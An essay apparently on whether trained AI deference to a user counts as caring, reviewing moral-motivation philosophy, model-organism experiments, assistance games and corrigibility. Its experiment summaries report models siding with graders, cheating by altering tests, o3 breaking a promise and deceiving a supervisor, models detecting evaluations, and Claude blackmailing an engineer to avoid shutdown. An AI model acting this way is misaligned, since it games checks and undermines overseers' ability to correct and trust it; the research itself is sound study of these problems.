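A motive can begin for one reason and continue for another. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, quotes Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's point that a desire that first derives from the desire to be moral may later operate independently of it. Someone might start visiting a lonely neighbor out of duty and come to enjoy the neighbor's company. Frank, too, could come to care about his family for their own sake.

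Carbonell also argues that underived desires are often stubborn. A committed painter who decides that morality requires giving up art can't simply stop wanting to paint, and we might doubt the painter's commitment if the desire vanished overnight. So motives that changed instantly with every change of judgment would be some evidence that a person cared about particular things only as a means to doing right.

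### Whether the general desire is a vice

Several philosophers deny that there is anything wrong with wanting to do whatever is right. Svavarsdóttir says that externalists need only claim that this desire is part of a good person's motivation, alongside direct concern for things like honesty and kindness. Carbonell describes several uses for it. It can support a new resolution not to drive while sleepy until the driver's other motives are strong enough to do so. It can also lead someone who doesn't know whether it is right to raise the minimum wage to find out before voting, which a direct desire for either result would not do. In Lillehammer's hardest case, a father reports his son for murder, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be strange to think less of the father because he did not desire his son's death for its own sake.

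Zhang defends Smith but accepts that good people may have both kinds of desire. Zhang borrows R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as an investment of interest in something that doesn't deserve it. Zhang argues that a person who cares about rightness itself is a moral fetishist even if they also care about other things, just as a man who loves his shoe collection as a companion is still a shoe fetishist if he cares about other things too.

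This argument depends on whether rightness deserves concern, and Howard sets out a reason to think it doesn't. Tallness is a measure of height, but tallness doesn't itself have a height. Rightness may similarly measure how well moral reasons support an act, in which case people should care about the reasons and not the measure. But caring only about particular reasons can lead people to act wrongly. Someone who always wants a fair division, for example, would divide disputed land fairly even when this had catastrophic effects and was therefore wrong.

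The dispute is still open. Bosco argued in 2025 that people don't usually see a de dicto desire as a vice in other areas of life. In one example, Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. If she wanted foods high in vitamin K for their own sake, following that desire could harm her once she started taking warfarin, a drug that makes such foods risky. Bosco also imagines a voter called Sean who would be better off under the libertarians but votes for the social democrats because he decides that doing what is right matters more. It seems harsh to call this a vice, though his vote alone wouldn't show that this was his motive. Smith has changed his mind about several other parts of *The Moral Problem*, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he still treats some necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation as part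 of the central problem in the field.

Trained systems, like people, can have various motives for the same behavior, but Smith's question about what makes a person good doesn't carry over to them. A friend who wanted Mara to have morning meetings only because she wants them might seem cold, but an assistant with that motive would meet Christiano's definition of alignment. When an assistant's bookings follow its beliefs about Mara's wishes, it may be booking mornings as a means to her getting what she wants. Its belief about her wish may instead directly trigger the aim of booking mornings, with no general desire behind it. Or the wording of her message may cause both the belief and the booking, in which case changing the belief in some other way would not change the booking. The assistant could also want Mara to be well rested and have learned that she asks for whatever leaves her rested.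 It would then serve her wishes until she asked for something that would leave her tired, such as a meeting at midnight.

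## What experiments on language models show about trained deference

Training might give an assistant a patchwork of deferential habits rather than the single disposition we assume when we ask why it defers to people. It might follow Mara's wishes about meeting times but not about the wording of her emails, or follow them only while she is typing. This would matter most to the view that general deference is caring, since on that view such an assistant cares less than one that would serve any wish she might have. On the third view, breadth is one more property that a system's deference may have or lack.

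### From invented preferences to a score

The most direct evidence comes from a belief-tracking test by Højmark and colleagues, which compares two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about who prefers what. The researchers invented preferences for four parties: the grader, users of AI coding assistants worldwide, OpenAI's leadership, and European law. They included European law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

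The preferences concerned three points of style in the programming language Python, none of which has a right answer. A programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a step-by-step loop. Text can go in double or single quotation marks. Code can catch an error and carry on, or stop when one occurs.

A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each party and each preference. One was the transcript of a staff meeting at which OpenAI's leaders announced that double quotes reflected the company's values. The documents described what a party wanted but never showed an AI model responding to that preference, because a model that read about other models using double quotes might have copied them regardless of what it believed anyone wanted.

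Suppose the test sets users against the grader over comprehensions. One copy of the model learns that users want comprehensions and the grader wants loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. Let R₁ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses comprehensions, and R₂ the share for the second. The score is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive Δ means that the model sides with users, and a negative one that it sides with the grader. If R₁ is 90% and R₂ is 40%, Δ is 2.197 − (−0.405), or about 2.60. A model that strongly favors comprehensions might have rates of 99% and 90%, which give 4.595 − 2.197, or about 2.40. The plain differences, 50 and 9 percentage points, would make the second model look far less responsive, because rates near 100% have little room to differ. The logarithm is infinite if a copy always or never uses comprehensions,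 so the researchers added one imaginary program with comprehensions and one without to every count.

### A model trained to please users

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whose wishes it follows, so nobody can tell whether the test has given the right answer. Højmark and colleagues therefore built model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can check a test for it. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One was to please the grader, one OpenAI's leadership and one users. The user organism is the closest of the three to an assistant with general deference. The researchers made it in four steps:

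1. They placed gpt-oss-120b in a workspace whose documents gave the conflicting preferences of users, the grader and the leadership, and instructed it to act for users. Each run ended with an action, such as a code edit or a recommendation.
2. A second model acted as judge and kept only the runs in which the final action matched what users had said they wanted.
3. The researchers removed the instruction and had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the reasoning in each run. The original reasoning often cited the instruction. The new version presented pleasing users as an aim of the model's own, and the actions stayed exactly as they were.
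4. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on the 6,614 resulting transcripts, which means that they trained it further to reproduce them.

The organism thus learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning. The rewriting also makes its stated reasons poor evidence about its motives. In one test, after learning that users prefer single quotes, the organism reasoned that it wanted "to maximize my user's satisfaction", recalled what developers say on forums, and used single quotes. An agent with a de dicto desire would reason this way, from a general aim through a belief about what people want to a particular action. But the researchers had trained the organism to produce reasoning of this form. The reasoning might have guided its choice of quotation marks, or the organism might have learned to produce both without the reasoning affecting the choice.

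Before giving the organisms any of the invented preferences, the researchers checked the training by asking each organism whom it tried to please and by giving it new workspace tasks in which the three parties disagreed.

| Organism | Named its target when asked | Acted for its target in new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

On short Python tasks, which ask for a single function, the user organism followed users. Its gap against the grader, averaged over the three points of style, was +1.07, which means the odds that it would write in a given style were nearly three times higher when users wanted that style and the grader didn't than when the preferences were reversed. None of these preferences had appeared in its training as an organism, so it had applied what it learned to new wishes. Researchers had installed this disposition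 by imitation, and it passed a belief-tracking test.

The user organism did less well on the other three evaluations. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish its task. Another combines coding with a moral dilemma, and the last is a set of programming exercises done with tools. The user organism's gaps against the grader were −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, so it leaned slightly toward the grader. The grader and leadership organisms favored their targets on all four evaluations.

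Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to this organism, not to the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, so training the user organism had to overcome a bias that helped the grader organism. Earlier versions of the user organism also fell back on an "instruction hierarchy" that put OpenAI's policies above users' requests, even though their training data contained no such reasoning. During development, more varied data and longer training reduced the lean toward the grader, which suggests more of both would remove it.

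The paper also says that the user organism had learned its persona least well. The table supports this only for what the organism said. When it had to act, it chose its target slightly more often than the others did, though with 54 samples per organism the differences mean little.

A score near zero could mean that the organism's deference to users was narrow and disappeared outside short tasks. It could also mean that the deference was broad but offset by a competing disposition of about equal strength, because the score measures only which of two parties has more influence. The remaining results favor the second explanation. The organism deferred to users over OpenAI's leadership and over European law on all four evaluations. Compared with the original model, its gap against the grader had also moved toward users on all four. Training seems to have added a disposition to please users without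 removing an older one to please graders. Mara's assistant might likewise be disposed both to do as she asks and to do whatever once earned good marks, and which disposition is stronger might vary with the task.

The averages hide some variation, however. Outside the short tasks, the gap against the grader was positive only for error handling, and only in the promise and moral-dilemma evaluations. Teaching the organisms the invented preferences also weakened the trait under study. Afterward, they acted for their targets in only 37% to 46% of workspace tasks, though still about three times as often as for either rival.

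### Belief transfer

A leadership organism, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders, guessed from European law what those leaders must want. Højmark and colleagues call such inferences belief transfer. In their first design, belief transfer shifted each organism's style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the results could not show whom that organism had learned to please.

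Belief transfer also suggests that the organisms learned more than a collection of rules about particular cues. A rule such as "use comprehensions when a document says that the leadership wants them" would not have applied to a regulation. In its stated reasoning, the organism inferred a wish from the regulation and used a comprehension because of that wish. General deference and de dicto caring both include the step of inferring a wish, which rules about particular cues lack.

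The researchers allow that the model may not be inferring anything. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one party's taste may blur the model's distinctions between that party and the others, so that it attributes a taste for comprehensions to all of them. But belief transfer isn't necessarily an error. If Mara's employer starts praising people who hold morning meetings, an assistant that serves only Mara may reasonably guess that she now wants them too.

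Giving the parties opposite preferences blocks this inference only if the model recalls both. When the researchers asked the leadership organism what European law preferred, it answered correctly as little as 27% of the time. Further checks suggested that the organisms had often learned such facts but failed to recall them. A model that recalls only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shares it, in which case following the grader's taste would be an attempt to please users.

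### When the grader and the developer disagree

Højmark and colleagues then tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training. As the run went on, o3 sided more and more with the grader against each of the other parties. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

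The promise task used honesty in place of coding style. Late in the run, o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. Early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

Two models from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, show a similar effect. Redwood had rewarded them for any program that passed its automatic tests, and both learned to cheat by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues then gave them the invented preferences about comprehensions. The grader's average advantage was 86 percentage points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in its version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned cheating, so a narrow rule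 such as "edit the test file" can't explain the difference. Learning one way to cheat had apparently made the models more disposed in general to do what graders reward.

This may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result also comes from a single run, so it is hard to say which features of training matter.

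Even a clear effect doesn't show the model's motive. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. Their measure doesn't separate the two, because both change their behavior when they learn that the grader's preferences have changed. Likewise, for the user organism, the measure doesn't show whether a desire to please users is, in the terms of the debate about moral motivation, derived from some other desire.

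Some models also believed they were being tested. In trials where the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, one model chose the users' style because it thought graders would reward it for siding with users. Another decided that the grader's preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both models would have looked loyal to someone other than the grader, though the first was trying to please the grader. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioral alignment tests. Teaching preferences through documents reduces this problem. The researchers searched the transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting what it had learned, but they are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

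### Why varied training favors general strategies

Developers train assistants on many kinds of tasks, and there are mathematical reasons to expect this to produce general dispositions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

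A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can handle each kind of task with either a special rule for that kind or one general strategy, and that both always succeed. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of any special rule. Each training step multiplies the weight of whatever could have solved the task by 1.1. The general strategy applies to every task, so after 100 steps its weight has grown by a factor of about 13,800.

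With two kinds of task, each special rule gets 50 of the steps and grows by a factor of about 117. The general strategy grows 117 times as much as each rule, which is not enough to make up for its poor start. With ten kinds of task and the same amount of training, each special rule gets only 10 steps and grows by a factor of 2.6. The general strategy now grows about 5,300 times as much as each rule and overtakes them.

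*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which a model that rarely reasons about reward at first can end up doing so most of the time if its training is diverse enough. The diversity needed rises by roughly the same factor with each tenfold drop in the initial probability of such reasoning.

A general disposition can also spread without anyone rewarding it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

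change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)

where z is 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The average of w is 1. Suppose half of a model's responses begin by working out what the person wants. The developer rewards only code that runs, but these responses run more often, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, and the share of responses that consider the person's wishes rises from 50% to 60%. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates from their equation closely matched the changes they measured.

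This supports the idea that training yields general deference, but doing whatever the grader rewards is an equally general strategy. The two strategies earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what people want. When the grader makes a mistake, doing what it rewards earns more. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the standard remedy for a model that has learned a bad proxy is to add cases in which the proxy and the real objective favor different behavior. That may fail here because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward always scores well.

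Imitation separated two strategies that reward could not, because the transcripts for the user organism included many cases in which users and the grader disagreed and the model sided with users. But training like o3's might easily overwhelm the resulting disposition.

### How far good behavior spreads

Other experiments measured how far training in one setting changes behavior in another. They concern ethical conduct more than deference, but use similar training methods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested an older version of its model Claude on fictional dilemmas. In each, the model could achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. It did something wrong 22% of the time.

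To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and resisted the temptation to do wrong. The rate of wrongdoing fell only to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that told the model, among other things, to think carefully about the role of AI and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, much as Højmark and colleagues had done. The AI in these transcripts also resisted temptation, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

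In an even better set of transcripts, users described ethical dilemmas of their own and the AI gave thoughtful advice, without facing any temptation itself. Training on this "difficult advice" matched the best earlier result with a twenty-eighth as much text. It also did best on a broader audit of the model's behavior, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas had not improved results on audits that differed from those dilemmas. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%.

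The results fit the idea that the model had learned the reasons and not just the actions, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work. The transcripts with better explanations may also have described a more consistent character, which the model then imitated in new situations. In either case, whether a trained disposition generalizes seems to depend on more than whether the training examples show the right behavior.

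Seemingly irrelevant details of the training mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers took conversations in which users made harmful requests and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Training on these conversations improved behavior in the dilemmas faster than training on the plain ones. The researchers think Claude's earlier safety training, much of which was ordinary chat, left it unprepared for situations in which it could act through tools. Similarly, an assistant that learned to respect Mara's wishes in conversation might fail to respect them when it starts editing her files.

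Broad effects like these may be the exception. Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside Claude. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from experience, not an experimental result, but it comes from the company that trained the models in the more encouraging study.

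Work outside Anthropic has had mixed results as well. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved its behavior on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, obtained the same result with gpt-oss-20b but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

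### What each view can claim

Tests of coding style provide little evidence of caring if caring requires pursuing an outcome. When a user wants comprehensions, writing them is itself the outcome the user wants, whereas requesting a morning slot may not result in a morning meeting. The second step in making the user organism had the same limitation. The judge kept a run if its final action matched what users had said they wanted, and nobody checked what the action led to. That procedure would select an assistant that matches slot names to wishes just as readily as one that tries to get Mara the meeting she wants.

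The promise task separates action from result, because the model uses the forbidden tool to finish its work. In one transcript, a late version of o3 considered admitting that it could not complete the task honestly. It predicted that the grader's tests would fail if it did, and broke its promise. Dickinson's belief criterion requires choosing an action for its expected result, as o3 seems to have done here, but the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration and did not vary what the tool does. If the transcript is a sign that o3 was pursuing an outcome, the outcome was a grader's approval, and o3 deceived a supervisor to get it.

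Someone who thinks general deference is caring can draw more support from the user organism, which served wishes it had never encountered in training. Across the organisms, a party with a large advantage on one of the three points of style usually had a large advantage on the others. We would expect that pattern from a single disposition rather than a separate rule for each style, though each comparison rested on only three pairs of parties. Someone who holds this view can treat the mixed results as partial caring, but must also accept that, by the same standard, the late version of o3 cared more about what the grader rewarded than about what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

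These experiments support the third view most, because they show that a disposition can extend to new wishes without extending to new situations. The user organism followed an invented preference for single quotes in short tasks, but in longer ones it gave slightly less weight to users than to the grader. Kutasov's team also found that Claude behaved considerably worse in one of their dilemmas when the AI in the story had another name, as if its training had attached good behavior to the character called Claude. Even after later training on documents about its constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself. In a system like this, a name may trigger the goal of behaving well, just as a typed request may trigger the goal of serving Mara.

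## Tests of whether a system works to learn what people want

A belief-tracking test gives a system evidence about what people want and then measures what it does. A researcher can also leave the evidence incomplete and see whether the system looks for more. An assistant that wants Mara to get what she wants has a reason to find out what that is and to fix anything that makes it misjudge her. A habit of acting on the inferred wish gives it no such reason, because the habit works the same way whether the guess is good or bad. The third point on which the views disagree is whether any behavior can still distinguish habit from caring. If any can, a test with incomplete evidence is a natural place to look for it.

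### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Mara wants an afternoon meeting and a 0.3 probability that she wants a morning one. Booking the half of the day she wants scores 1, and booking the other half scores 0. If the assistant books the afternoon now, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks first, it will certainly book the right half, but interrupting her lowers the score by c, so its expected score is 1 − c. Asking has the higher expected score when c is below 0.3.

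This 0.3 is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula for a question q:

value of q = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. V(b) is the expected score of the best action under the present belief b, and b_y is the belief the agent would hold after answer y. The agent should ask the question when the question's value is greater than the score lost by asking it.

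Each row of the table after the first changes one feature of Mara's case.

| Situation | Expected score if it books now | Expected score after her answer, before subtracting c | Asking pays when c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| It is 95% sure that she wants the afternoon | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| A meeting in the wrong half scores −9 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Her answer is wrong 10% of the time | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
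| The calendar books the requested half 90% of the time | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| The calendar picks a half at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A midday slot would be worth 0.9 to her either way | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

*CAPTURE* (2026) proves the rule behind the row on unreliable answers, which is that a system should ask when its chance of making a mistake is greater than the penalty for asking, c, plus the answer's error rate. In that row, the chance of a mistake is 0.3 and the error rate is 0.1, so the system should ask when c is below 0.2.

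The random calendar is the most useful row for a tester. The assistant is as unsure about what Mara wants as in the original case, but no answer could help it get her the right meeting. An assistant that asks because it is unsure would still ask, while one that asks in order to get her what she wants would not.

Asking by itself reveals little, since training can make g return a question whenever b is close to even. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods that asked about equally often differed considerably in how well they judged this. Even sensitivity to cost can come from training. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) cites work in which Jonathan Berant and others trained models to adapt their questions to a stated cost. It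 would be stronger evidence if a system's questions also followed the threshold at costs and in settings unlike those it trained on. For example, an assistant trained only on costs stated in points would ask less readily on learning that Mara is on a plane, and more readily on learning that she is sitting next to the phone with nothing to do.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share an objective that only the human knows at the start. The machine asks questions and defers because it is uncertain what the person prefers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the game in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". An article in Quanta Magazine lists Russell's three principles for this approach: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are,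 and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. The objective is close to de dicto caring, which is caring that people get what they want, whatever that is. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it.

In the off-switch game, Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also let Harriet decide. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that the room is worth more than 0 to her, with an average of 30, and she accepts. Otherwise, she switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, compared with 10 if Robbie books the room without letting her decide.

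Russell and colleagues proved that a robot, Robbie, will generally prefer to let a person, Harriet, decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. The proof assumes that Harriet knows what is good for her. Suppose that acting without asking has an expected value of 10, and that consulting her has an expected value of 18 − 26e, where e is the fraction of the time she gives the wrong verdict. Once e exceeds about 31%, Robbie would serve Harriet better, by its own estimates, if it stopped consulting her. A tester who sees a system stop asking therefore needs to know how reliable the system takes the person to be.

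In a longer game, the human can teach as well as answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that the human's best move depends partly on what the robot believes, and that what the robot should infer from a move depends on the human's whole strategy. If Mara knows that the assistant learns from her calendar, she might accept a morning invitation partly to show it what she likes. An assistant that treated her acceptance as an ordinary choice would learn less from it.

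One recent implementation is a Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues. People judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by the usual combination of pretraining and imitation, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest that ordinary chat assistants might ask too few questions because developers commonly train them to produce individual responses that people rate highly, and a clarifying question tends to be a disappointing response. If this is right, an assistant trained this way that still asked whenever a question was worth asking would be better evidence of caring than one whose developers had rewarded it for asking.

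### When people and language models ask

People are more likely to ask clarifying questions when they are uncertain and when more is at stake, but the relationship is rough. In Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues' *Act or Clarify?* (2026), 118 people rated how likely they would be to respond to a request in various ways. In one scenario, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and the kitchen has one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does little harm, but in another scenario the person could break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two options instead of one, and no further when there were three. They rose by only about 4 points when mistakes were more harmful.

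In another experiment, 125 people chose how to reply in situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When they didn't know what the customer would like, they tended to recite the whole list if it was short and ask about the customer's preferences if it was long. Reciting a short list is like offering Mara's midday slot, since it is good enough whatever the person wants. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people ask more as their expected loss from acting without full information grows. People who presumably do care respond only loosely to stakes, so it would be unfair to require an AI system to hit the threshold exactly.

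Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models adjust their questions to the person giving instructions. The models built block structures for two speakers, Pia and Lisa, who sometimes left out a color or a number. The natural guess was that a new stack should match the previous one. This was always right for Pia but wrong for Lisa on 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Asking therefore guaranteed a gain of 5 points, while guessing with a probability p of being right had an expected value of 20p − 10, so asking was better when p was below 0.75. A good builder would ask Pia a few questions at most, until her reliability was clear, and keep asking Lisa.

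| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models distinguished much between the speakers. GPT-5.1 hardly asked questions, and Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, GPT-5.1 and Gemini were clearly less confident with Lisa. Both models had information that should have guided their questions but did not use it. These models are now about a year old, and the penalty for each question was always 5 points in the main experiment. In a pilot without the penalty, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

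Newer models also have trouble working out which questions matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. A simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records but answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" A solver calculated how much each missing fact could affect the best plan. Many of the facts that mattered had a "twin" that sounded equally important but made no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not.

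An agent that asked only because something was unknown would discover the facts that mattered and their twins, which didn't matter, equally often. The three models that asked regularly discovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This difference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, 58–98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when the models had every fact from the start.

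The models' weak preference for useful facts is better evidence about what they can foresee than about what they want. To know which fact matters, an agent has to work out how the plan would change if the fact were true, which is hard in a large problem. The weak preference therefore doesn't establish that the models didn't care whether their plans worked.

Difficulty is a less convincing excuse in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of all 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. On tasks that required taking action, agents asked in 78% of cases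 when the user wanted to review things first and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Much of their asking seems to have been compliance with the user's wish to be consulted, which a general habit of deferring could also produce.

### Varying the cost and the stakes

In the original case, raising the stakes tenfold raises the value of an answer from 0.3 to 3. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that coding agents make any such adjustment. The researchers wrote 2,208 versions of instructions for 69 kinds of software maintenance work. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target ("the old one" might fit several), and whether the system was contained or shared, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Warnings of wider damage barely reduced the agents' readiness to act. When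 they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended 56–68% of the time.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing stakes, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers had switched off the step in which a user approves each action, and an agent might have taken this to mean that nobody wanted interruptions. They also changed only the wording of the instruction and left the system the same, so an agent that inspected the system might have had reason to discount the warning.

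Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for gathering information, although their agent got it from tools rather than people. The agent had to read a data file in an unknown format. It could test its guesses about the format first or run its code straight away, and each step reduced its eventual reward. The relative penalty for running the code varied eightfold across tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, always tested first, whatever the penalties. It did so even after reinforcement learning on tasks with the same range of penalties, so training that rewarded the right trade-off still resulted in a fixed routine.

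The same model could make the trade-off when it was given the probabilities. Ding and colleagues gave it a puzzle in which a prize is in one of three boxes and each look inside a box shrinks the prize. The model followed the best strategy 94% of the time when they stated the probabilities and 23% of the time when they didn't. In the file task, too, giving it estimated probabilities made it adjust to the penalty for gathering information. A system that ignores this penalty may therefore lack a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, and a tester should supply one before concluding that the system doesn't care about the result.

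Dong and colleagues varied the points awarded for a correct answer (1 for guessing an animal, 10 for diagnosing an illness) and the points deducted for each question (0.01 to 0.20). A separate program, not the language model, decided when to ask. It got probabilities from the model, calculated the value of each possible question, and asked one only if its value exceeded the penalty. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though at the highest penalty it asked too much and scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. Telling the model to ask when necessary gave worse and less consistent results.

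This program's success is awkward for the view that general deference is caring. If caring depends on the whole pattern of behavior, adding a few lines of arithmetic to an assistant makes it care more. Someone who holds the view could accept this, since the system that now serves Mara includes the program. The arithmetic also counts in the system's favor on the view that caring requires pursuing an outcome, because the system uses it to choose questions by what they are expected to achieve.

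None of these experiments let the model decide whether to ask while varying both the burden on a person of answering and the harm a mistake would do. Such an experiment would be easy to run with Mara's assistant. A researcher could state the probabilities, so that poor estimates would not spoil the result, and vary the stakes and the burden of interrupting her, c, well outside the range used in training. The assistant should ask less often as c passes the threshold, and the threshold should change with the stakes. The assistant should stop asking when it is given the random calendar.

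A system that wanted a good rating would also ask questions if raters liked them. The researcher could check for this with a case where the question helps Mara but the grader marks the assistant down for asking it. Passing all these tests would rule out a simple habit of asking when unsure, but it would not prove that the system cares, since a large enough collection of learned responses could also pass.

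### Repairing its own mistakes

Asking Mara corrects one guess, but the assistant may also have a fault that spoils many, such as a bug that records morning invitations she declined as accepted. If the bug would ruin one booking in ten and 50 bookings lie ahead, repairing it would save 5 meetings on average, so the assistant should report it even if that takes a long conversation. If only one booking remains, the repair would save an average of 0.1 meetings. An assistant that merely acts on the inferred wish has no reason to report the bug, because it can still infer a wish from the faulty records. An assistant that wanted morning meetings for their own sake would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

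Researchers call an AI system "corrigible" if it helps people find and correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. In the essay *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano argues that a system serving its overseer's present preferences would be corrigible without being separately designed for it, because the overseer wants it to be. If the overseer presses the off button, the system turns off "because that's what the overseer prefers." The system does not need a very accurate picture of human preferences to predict that people want the button to work and don't want to be deceived. Even if it knows only roughly what its overseer wants, it can tell that the overseer would like it to know better. Christiano describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts close enough to being corrigible will help remove its remaining flaws.

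Robbie's reason for deferring to Harriet is different, because it weakens as Robbie becomes more certain of what she wants. Christiano worries that a machine in an assistance game might get a person's values slightly wrong and then resist that person's attempts to correct it. A tester could make the assistant almost certain that Mara wants an afternoon meeting and then have her tell it to stop. If it defers only because it is uncertain about meeting times, it may carry on. If it serves her present preferences, and Christiano is right about such systems, it will stop, because her wish that it stop is one of those preferences.

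Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks corrigibility is safer as a system's only goal than as a by-product of serving preferences. Suppose a system overrates how much happiness matters to people. Its overseer would want to hear about this flaw, but by the system's flawed standard, fixing it would leave people worse off. It is unclear which consideration the system would act on. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training models solely to empower a "principal", the person in charge, to understand and correct them. Such a model would point out its possible defects and ask for advice before doing anything ambiguous or irreversible.

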